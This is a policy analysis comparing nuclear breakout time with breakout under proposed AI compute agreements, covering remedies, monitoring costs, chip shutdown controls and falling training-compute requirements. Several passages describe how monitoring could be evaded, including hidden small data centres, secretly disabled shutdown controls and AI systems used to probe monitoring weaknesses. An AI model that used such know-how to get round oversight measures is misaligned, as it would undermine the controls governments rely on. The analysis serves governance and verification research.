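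Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This might make the threat more credible, but it would also make false alarms disastrous, and the detection methods researchers have tested so far produce false alarms.

### Remedies

An agreement can lengthen breakout by reversing any of the preparations, though some are much easier to reverse than others.

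| Remedy | What the actor loses | How it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Diluting enriched uranium | The enrichment work | Enrich it again |
| Exporting enriched uranium | The enrichment work and the material | Get it back or start from natural uranium |
| Storing centrifuges or chips | Capacity, for a while | Reinstall them |
| Destroying centrifuges or chips | Capacity | Make new ones |
| Deleting model weights | The training | Use a hidden copy or repeat the run |
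| Capping chip production | Future capacity | Restart the factories |

Dilution reverses enrichment but doesn't remove the uranium-235. If Iran diluted its 440 kg of 60% enriched uranium to 5% with natural uranium, it would have about 6,100 kg, still enough for ten significant quantities. But the work needed to make one significant quantity would rise from about 60 SWU to 1,200. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need three months to do that work instead of five days. If Iran exported the stock, the plant would need about 13 months, because it would have to start from natural uranium.

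Dismantling machines lengthens breakout time less if their owner can reinstall them, as Iran could with the IR-2m centrifuges it stored under the 2015 agreement. Moving chips from a data centre to a warehouse would have the same weakness. The reserve stocks in Plan A are standby capacity of this kind, which both governments would deliberately keep in case the deal collapsed.

Deleting weights is hard to verify because the owner could have kept a copy. Even if nobody did, deletion would delay an actor with 100,000 H100s by less than a day in Beam's case. Deletion works best together with a limit on chips, just as the caps on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges did far more together than either would have done alone. Knowledge is even harder to remove, because researchers would still know a published algorithm after an agreement banned its use.

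A cap on chip production leaves existing chips in place but stops the overhang from growing. Forethought leans towards this approach, which would at first ban new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips if monitoring later proved reliable. Allowing chip production first and cutting back later would be much harder, because governments would have to persuade companies to give up expensive data centres and factories.

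The main drawback is that improving AI through software is probably less safe, because developers would have fewer chips for methods that are easier to monitor. Better software is also more likely than chips to reach hidden programmes. To reduce this risk, Forethought suggests stronger security, algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, and software designed to run badly on hardware outside the lawful projects. It expects these precautions to solve only part of the problem and describes its preference as tentative.

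A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan made a more drastic proposal. China, the United States and its allies would destroy many of their existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories need. Unlike the other remedies here, the proposal also addresses people, by dispersing the engineering teams. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, in line with the estimate of a decade or more by Scher and colleagues.

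One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret programme with 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world with almost no lawful data centres, though it would have little strategic value in a world full of them. The reader put the odds that spies would find such a programme at more than 70%, and added that most of its chips would fail within about five years and be hard to replace.

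The choice therefore depends partly on how long chips last and how well governments can find hidden ones. Destroying the industry would lengthen both open and covert breakout if a hidden programme would run out of working chips within a few years. If the programme could keep its chips running for decades, destroying the industry would still protect well against open breakout but would leave the hidden programme with no lawful competitor.

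## How much breakout time is enough, and does it stay enough?

Breakout time is long enough if other parties can notice a violation, agree on what it is and stop it before the actor finishes. The IAEA has long used this idea to set working deadlines, but they leave little or no time for a response. Proposals for AI agreements set targets of months or years. But chips can keep accumulating while everyone complies, so a breakout time that was long enough at the start may later be too short.

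### The IAEA's deadlines

The agency starts from conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. It then sets a detection goal, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
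| Their compounds and mixtures, not irradiated | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times come from the IAEA's current glossary. The detection goals come from an earlier edition, which Cochran quotes in his paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear activities. For other states, the agency may allow itself more time.

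Inspectors meet a goal by visiting often enough. If they visit a store of plutonium metal once a month, a state that removes some the day after a visit has about 30 days before the next one. It would need only 7 to 10 days to make weapon parts, so inspectors who kept to their schedule could arrive three weeks too late. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. A state that took the shortest estimated time would finish two months before the deadline with irradiated fuel and nine months before it with low-enriched uranium.

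Cochran thinks the estimate of 7 to 10 days is realistic, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, and he is puzzled that the goal is so much longer. But a shorter goal would not solve the problem he cares about most, which is that 10 days is too little time for the agency's staff to prepare a report for its governing board, or for the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. He also says that actual inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency is short of money and member states resist.

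He therefore wants to lengthen breakout time instead of relying on faster inspections. Under his proposal, states without nuclear weapons could not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or unirradiated highly enriched uranium, and could not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at any scale. This would greatly restrict civilian industry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it.

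The goals deserve less criticism for two reasons. First, the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, because few states would be as well prepared as they assume. Second, the legal purpose of inspections is not only to detect diversion in time but also to deter it through the risk of early detection. Even detection that comes too late to stop a diversion may deter a government that fears the consequences. The agency's newer plans for individual states partly reflect this, since they can require a certain probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. But deterrence is weaker if a government expects the finished weapon to protect it from punishment.

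### Is a year enough?

The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran a year from having enough material for a weapon. Whether a year was enough depends on how other governments planned to respond.

A breakout time of one year leaves ample time to use military force. Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025 lasted 12 days. By Heinonen's estimates, if Iran had broken out openly, detection and formal action by the IAEA's board would have taken up to a month, leaving about 11 months. If Iran had hidden the work, confirmation would have taken at least three months, leaving up to nine.

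Diplomacy is much slower. The full agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, 26 months after the interim deal of November 2013, even though Iran was willing to negotiate. A year would therefore be too short to negotiate a new settlement. It might be enough to bring a violator back to an existing agreement, if the other parties had already decided which sanctions to impose. The best argument for a year is that governments could try pressure first and still have time to use force if it failed.

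The main argument against relying on a one-year breakout time is that the estimate applied only to declared plants. Cochran argues that a state with a small hidden enrichment plant could turn low-enriched uranium into weapon parts within weeks or months. He also doubts that the IAEA's goal of detecting diversion of such uranium within a year gives useful warning. If inspectors had taken the full year, Iran could have completed a breakout before they raised the alarm. A year of breakout time is therefore useful only if inspections happen much more often than once a year.

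Disputes over what counts as a breach can also use up breakout time. Heinonen thought such disputes could last many months, and a government that wanted to delay a response would have reason to prolong them.

Iran reduced its one-year breakout time in steps from July 2019 rather than racing to produce weapons material, and the attacks came almost six years later. A longer initial breakout time would have delayed this process but not prevented it. Governments that want a year's warning also have to decide in advance what they will do when the estimate falls to nine months, and then to six.

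### Two to three years for AI

The September 2026 proposal on LessWrong, which would keep every actor two to three years from a dangerous capability, borrows its method from the Iran agreement but sets a larger margin. Its author thinks institutions need at least one year to react, partly because many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year. AI progress is also harder to predict than enrichment. The author would rather aim for three years and actually get one than aim for one year and get four months.

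In both examples, the estimate is three times too long. Planning for an error of that size is reasonable, but the real error could be much larger. Under the assumptions compared in the previous section, a year's worth of AI progress in 2040 might take three weeks or 14 hours, a 36-fold difference. A threefold margin would offer little protection against an error that large.

The target would also be hard to reach now. The proposal defines the dangerous capability as either fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. Its author believed the leading developers were only one to two years from the first, so an agreement to freeze AI at the current frontier would already miss the target. The author's first instinct was to delete the strongest models, including GPT-6.

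Deleting models could not set anyone back further than the best models already published, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the frontier. At the same rate of progress, an actor starting from those models would need between 18 and 32 months. Deleting the strongest models might therefore achieve a breakout time of two years, but to reach three, governments would also have to cut the number of chips. Even 18 months may be optimistic, since researchers would still remember how they built the deleted models.

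The proposal would let an overseeing body tighten the limits later. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, for example, the body could order the deletion of the strongest permitted model and let everyone keep the next one down. This would help keep breakout time constant, but every reduction would take something valuable from companies that had obeyed the rules. I think an agreement would have a harder time surviving these reductions than a strict limit set at the beginning.

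### Why Finke recommends only four months

Finke's four-month notice period serves a different purpose from the much longer breakout-time targets. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leading members and has just started building a data centre. The members might want to leave the agreement to stay ahead. If the fastest construction takes four months, a member that gives notice when construction starts is free to resume training by the time the data centre is ready.

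Breakout time therefore has to be long enough for members to respond to a violator, but a notice period has to be short enough that a member can leave in time to respond to an outsider. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more warning of a lawful departure, but it would leave the departing country exposed for longer. A four-month notice period is fairly short by past standards, and would fall at the 28th percentile of a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

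The recommendation assumes that the members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing capacity. If they could track chip sales, they would see the threat before construction began and could accept a longer notice period. Faster construction would require a shorter one.

Notice also helps only if the departing country keeps its commitments until the notice period ends. A country with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of starting a run. Finke expects that concern for its reputation would be the country's main reason to wait if there were no shared control over chips.

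### How a pause shortens the time to respond

In Gan's model of two countries that have paused AI development, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the follower depends heavily on copying.

Let G be the gap between the two countries in AI capability. The follower closes it in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, a. It also learns from the leader's existing work, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. While the leader is halted, the gap therefore changes each month by:

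−(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then after t months it is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month and u is 3.9. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. The follower would need six months at its initial speed, but it slows down because there is less left to copy as the gap closes, and it has to cover the last part mostly through its own research.

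The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Gan's main results come from a fuller model, in which research speeds up as chips accumulate and AI systems improve, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The fuller model gives 12 months, while the simple formula would give about 16 with the same inputs.

The pause stops both countries' capability research, but their computing capacity keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. Quadrupling capacity only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same AI systems it had at the start, but can do research twice as fast. Its catch-up time is 12 months if it cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

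Because of the compute overhang, the time available to respond would fall by more than half over those two years, even though an outside observer would see no change in the two countries' AI systems. A detection system that takes 10 months to discover cheating would be good enough if the cheating began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the cheating was discovered.

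### How much monitoring would countries pay for?

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. The model gives each outcome a value:

- 2.5 for each country if both keep to the pause;
- 1.0 for each country if both race;
- 3.2 for a country whose secret advance succeeds;
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival succeeds.

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival discovers the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries race, which is worth 1.0 to each. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32% (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5).

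Let m be the average number of discoveries that monitoring would produce each month if a country were cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one discovery within the window is:

1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, and it measures how tempting it is to cheat. The monitoring needed for deterrence is therefore:

m = ξ / w

If the window halves, monitoring has to be twice as intense to deter cheating. But monitoring costs money, and cooperating raises a country's payoff by only 1.5, from 1.0 to 2.5. At the model's baseline cost of 27 units for each unit of monitoring intensity, m, neither country would pay for m above 1.5 / 27, or one expected discovery every 18 months. That level of monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

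| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to discovery needed for deterrence | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

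These levels of monitoring are surprisingly low. At the start, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout that takes 12. In the model, a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. A government that thinks a single breakout could be catastrophic would want that chance to be far lower. Reducing it to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would accept. Even at that maximum, 51% of breakouts begun on the first day would succeed.

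A cheaper monitoring system or a quicker restart would make the agreement last longer. The table shows the last month in which both countries would support it.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

31.8 months is effectively the whole planned three-year pause. After that, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. At the baseline cost, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, so the leader has a strong reason to keep its chips and staff ready. Keeping them ready would also make it easier for the leader to cheat.

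An agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Gan estimates that this would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both, extending the baseline agreement to month 25.5. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

#### How much depends on the inputs?

The date in month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control, which determine much of the result. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that every discovery is genuine, so nobody restarts because of a false alarm.

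Another assumption is that overtaking the halted leader is decisive, even if the lead is temporary. If only reaching the final milestone first mattered, the breakout would fail and the agreement would need less monitoring.

The date also depends heavily on how fast computing capacity is assumed to grow. Gan finds that it falls to month 10.9 if capacity doubles every three months instead of six. But Plan A, the agreement Gan uses as a test case, projects much slower growth during its pause from 2035 to 2040, between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Refitting Gan's model to twofold annual growth moves the date to about three years, and 1.6-fold growth moves it to a little over four. With the other inputs unchanged, the agreement might therefore last for most of the five-year pause. If capacity stopped growing, the window would not shrink, which is a strong argument for capping chip production during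 a pause.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The leader in the main example has a large advantage. The follower's own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing capacity, and the rest of the follower's progress comes from copying. Real rivals might be much closer. For a follower that does all its own research, Gan gives a different formula:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

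L is the follower's lag in months, d is the number of months since the pause began, and κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. Research capacity grows at the monthly rate γ, which is 0.058 if capacity doubles every year.

At the start of the pause, a follower with the same capacity as the leader and a six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because the follower has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. After a year of the pause, catching up takes only 2.4 months.

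Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the baseline monitoring cost, the two countries would never agree to a pause, because the catch-up time of 4.4 months is already below the 6.9 months they need. Halving that cost lowers the required window to 3.4 months, which makes an agreement between these near-equals possible. But the agreement might not last, because by the same formula the catch-up time would fall below 3.4 months after about five months.

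If the countries have equally capable AI, a cheating country is ahead from the first day, so there is no catch-up time to measure. The agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that a pause could last about a year if a decisive lead required as much progress as full-speed development makes in its first 12 months. If six months' worth were enough, no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost.

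Forethought points out that Plan A would let China nearly catch up with the United States in computing capacity and would make algorithms public. These changes might make the agreement fairer and easier to sign, but on Gan's assumptions they would also leave less time to respond to cheating.

### Is the threat to race again credible?

Deterrence also depends on whether the other country would respond. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth more to the leader (1.0) than continuing to wait (0.6). But that example assumes only a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the chance is 80% in the wider scenario the model is based on.

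At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. It is unclear how the two countries would get through the first six months.

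A lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, the leader would be willing to race from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth less, so the agreement would fail almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring.

### Destroying the violator's chips

Under Plan A, the other country responds differently, by switching off or destroying the violator's data centres. If this worked, it would stop the breakout instead of starting a race. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes the aim as making progress reversible. The threat applies to computing capacity built after the deal. Putting the new data centres in third countries should allow a rival to destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

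The exemption for older chips would soon matter little. If world capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, as Forethought expects, chips built before 2030 would provide only about 1% of it by 2033.

Forethought doubts that countries could detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of several days might let a violator finish, or at least copy its new model and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. Plan A permits some training, so detecting training with a power meter would not be enough, and inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden method among permitted ones. To help them, the plan would require frontier training sites to publish their designs and methods, but a violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere should train their systems to refuse such work, though the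 people who improve the monitoring also need to look for its weaknesses.

Destroying the chips might take too long as well. A violator could disrupt its rival's military operations, send troops to defend the data centres or secretly disable the shutdown controls on its chips. Forethought would ban a country from keeping any military forces near its own data centres. Shutdown controls should be faster than missiles if they work, but their speed depends on how often the chips need a message from the other country to keep running. If they needed one a day, a violator could keep using them for up to a day after the messages stopped.

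A third strong competitor would make the arrangement harder to manage. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones China could reach if Europe cheated, and China and Europe could cheat together.

Forethought worries most about whether countries would be willing to enforce the agreement. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country that has to attack is the one enforcing the agreement, so the expectation of retaliation discourages enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. The first option would immediately harm China's economy and might not stop the United States from winning, because the United States could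 have saved a copy of its new model. Companies would also lobby hard against destroying the data centres. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips when far less money was at stake.

China would therefore destroy the chips only if it were convinced that a race would be disastrous. Gan's response depends on the opposite belief, since a leader would restart only if it thought a race was survivable. A country that could make either threat could respond credibly to more kinds of cheating than a country that could make only one. But only destroying the chips could preserve the pause, and leaders' beliefs about the danger may change several times during a decade-long agreement.

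Other critics question how countries would decide to act. *AI 2040*, an essay that asks whether Plan A is actually a deal, objects that the plan describes the monitoring and the mutual threat in detail but includes no real procedures for making decisions. The countries would need a way to settle quickly whether a violation had occurred. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack, a seizure or a hasty response to a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests.

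The AI Futures Project already knew about the danger of a faster breakout, because Forethought had raised it in comments on a draft. The project's answer is the mutual threat, so doubts about whether anyone would carry out that threat affect a central part of its plan.

False alarms make it hard to reduce the delays by automating the response. The simulated power meter described earlier had a false alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute sample. Used continuously at one site, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year. Nobody could let it trigger an attack, and combining more evidence to reduce the errors would take time.

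Temporarily switching off the chips is a better first response than destroying them, because a government can turn them back on if the alarm was false. A mistake would interrupt service for a few days instead of destroying a data centre, so the government could act on weaker evidence, and inspectors could investigate while the site was idle. The main weakness is that a careful violator would try to disable the shutdown controls before starting the violation, so the other country would still need a way to destroy the chips if they kept running.

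## Where does compute differ from fissile material?

Analysts can calculate breakout time the same way in both fields, but an estimate for compute goes out of date much sooner. This is because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while a significant quantity of uranium stays fixed. AI can also speed up AI research, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. The main advantage of compute for anyone trying to control it is that very few companies can make advanced chips.

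| Property | Fissile material | Compute | Effect on AI breakout time | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End point | A mass that inspectors can measure | A capability that developers can test only after training | Depends on which limit stands in for danger | Lower |
| Requirement | Fixed | Falls every year | Shorter each year | Lower as the estimate ages |
| Compounding | None | AI helps with AI research | Could shorten suddenly | Lower |
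| Copying | Impossible | Quick and cheap | Almost none left for whoever gets a copy | Lower |
| Ordinary use | Few civil uses for highly enriched uranium | Most AI chips do commercial work | Shorter, because the capacity already exists | Lower |
| Supply chain | Many suppliers | One to three companies at key steps | Longer for anyone without chips | Higher |
| Physical signs | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and power use | Little, but affects the warning time | Higher for large sites, lower for small ones |

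### What the early comparisons claimed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how inspectors check nuclear treaties and whether similar methods could work for AI training on thousands of specialised chips. Baker concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear treaties had overcome, but only if they prepared. They would need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and an early inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly.

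The nuclear record supports qualified optimism about verification. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of treaty. But an earlier IAEA system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI training with uranium enrichment, likening chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. They noted that nuclear agreements concentrate on enrichment capacity because it largely determines breakout time, and they argued that governments could track chips in a similar way. They also listed two important limits to the analogy. Chips are not radioactive, and nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a trained model's weights.

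Later researchers have kept the proposal to track chips and the argument about concentrated supply, but they are less confident that compute is easy to quantify. Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute is easy to measure, report and verify, but Kimpson and colleagues later showed that a power meter alone can miss a great deal of hidden work. Governments have not finished Baker's preparations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says chip monitoring still has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand an attack by a state.

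### Measuring a mass and measuring a capability

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and other experts can repeat these measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Some researchers try to work out what a model has learned by examining its internals, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

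Because a FLOP limit is only a proxy for danger, an estimate could be right about when an actor will pass 10^24 FLOP but wrong by years about when it will have a dangerous model. People also disagree much more about where to set the threshold for AI. Cochran wanted to cut the significant quantity by a factor of about eight, while the strictest and loosest proposed FLOP limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

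### How fast do FLOP requirements fall?

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability because algorithms and training data improve. The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold a year.

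Other estimates are similar or much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months, including a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year. A commenter on its forum copy thought this was too high, partly because the estimate covers only the cost of reaching benchmark scores.

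Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay giving its author's personal view, reviews these studies and estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. It also reports that newer data widened the 2024 study's confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

The range is so wide partly because researchers have few models to compare. One common method is to choose a level of capability and see how much less computation later models needed to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this can produce a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI traces that figure to GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give the absurd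 figure.

The higher estimates may also be less relevant to breakout. Some of the measured gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. But a violator can't distil a dangerous model that nobody has built yet. The fastest rates are therefore a better measure of how quickly existing capabilities spread than of how quickly someone could reach a new one.

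### How a five-year limit would erode

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous model would need 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the agreement takes effect. The limit then has a 500-fold safety margin, and an actor with 100,000 H100s would need 145 days to train the model. The table shows these figures five years later if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls at a steady rate.

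| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s | When the requirement falls below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 × 10^25 | 19 days | 330 years | After 15 years |
| Twofold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.5 days | 77 years | After 9 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 × 10^24 | 14 hours | 10 years | After 5.7 years |
| Tenfold | 5 × 10^21 | 2 minutes | 9 days | After 2.7 years |

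If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold a year, training one would still exceed the limit after five years, but the breakout time on the large cluster would have dropped from 145 days to 14 hours. If it falls tenfold a year, then in less than three years an actor could train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit. By the end of the fifth year, training one would take nine days on the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored.

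These rates may not last. At 60-fold a year, the same calculation gives less than two minutes on 16 chips, which is implausible enough to cast doubt on the extrapolation.

Governments could lower the limit every year to preserve the 500-fold margin. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the limit would have to be 10^19 FLOP by then, which a single H100 could reach in seven hours.

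Governments could instead slow the improvement itself. Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which makes this more practical, but it would work much less well once AI systems could do the research.

#### Would a limit on compute slow the improvement?

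*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

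If most improvements work this way, past rates of progress partly reflect the growth of training runs. An agreement that stopped that growth would also slow the fall in FLOP requirements, so the lower rows of the table would be too pessimistic.

The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the main result extrapolates to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more compute. Better training data may also help small runs. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

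### When too little compute is needed

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the FLOP limit, or equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working because a violation needs too little compute. They look for this point in three parts of an agreement: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

They find that the search for hidden chips fails first, mostly because smaller sites don't need distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10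 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that sites become hard to detect below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

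Falling FLOP requirements bring violations closer to this point. In the five-year example, a violator willing to train for 145 days initially needs 100,000 H100s. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the violator needs only 10,000 after about two years and 100 after a little over six. If it falls tenfold a year, the violator needs 10,000 after one year and 100 after three. Counting chips in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

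Monitoring known chips remains more effective because inspectors know where they are and can cut the power to the whole site if monitoring fails. Tracking new chips also works when the limit is low, because every chip comes from one of a few factories. But both methods become more expensive as more actors acquire enough chips to break the agreement.

### Does progress speed itself up?

A stock of enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges any faster, but AI research could speed itself up in an intelligence explosion. The strength of this effect depends on how much efficiency improves each time researchers double the total research they have done:

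improvement in efficiency = 2^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a gain in efficiency lets a developer run proportionally more of them on the same chips. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research makes AI 2.8 times as efficient. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but 2.8 times as many AI researchers can do it, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.7, AI becomes only 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 23% longer. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

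Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI identifies two opposing errors in them. Many assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, which makes r too low if the real figure is tenfold. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. After weighing both errors, the essay rates a runaway acceleration as less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement within a year.

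*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how a shortage of chips could prevent such an acceleration. It describes an extreme case in which capability, C, depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and the amount of training compute, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. If A and T both start at 1, capability is 1. Making the algorithms 100 times better doesn't raise capability, because there is too little compute to use them. But if an actor already has 100 times as much compute, the same improvement raises capability from 100 to 10,000.

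If this is roughly right, a cap on chips would protect against a sudden advance in algorithms, while a pause that let chips accumulate would make such an advance more dangerous. That supports Forethought's preference for capping chip production. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for why past algorithms worked best on large runs: developers had ever more compute and looked for ways to use it. Under a cap, they might look for algorithms that work well on small runs instead.

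The uncertainty about r has no equivalent in separative work. Nobody can measure r for research that AI systems have not yet taken over. If r turned out to be well above 1, an estimate of breakout time based on past progress would be too long. Even a small error in r could change the forecast from a slowdown to an acceleration.

### What happens after someone copies a model?

When a state moves 8 kg of plutonium out of a store, 8 kg less remains, so inspectors can compare the records with what is left. Copying a model, however, leaves the original unchanged. Barnett puts the weights of the leading published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly.

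A uranium breakout is easier to reverse than a compute breakout. Inspectors can weigh the material a state gives up, while Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

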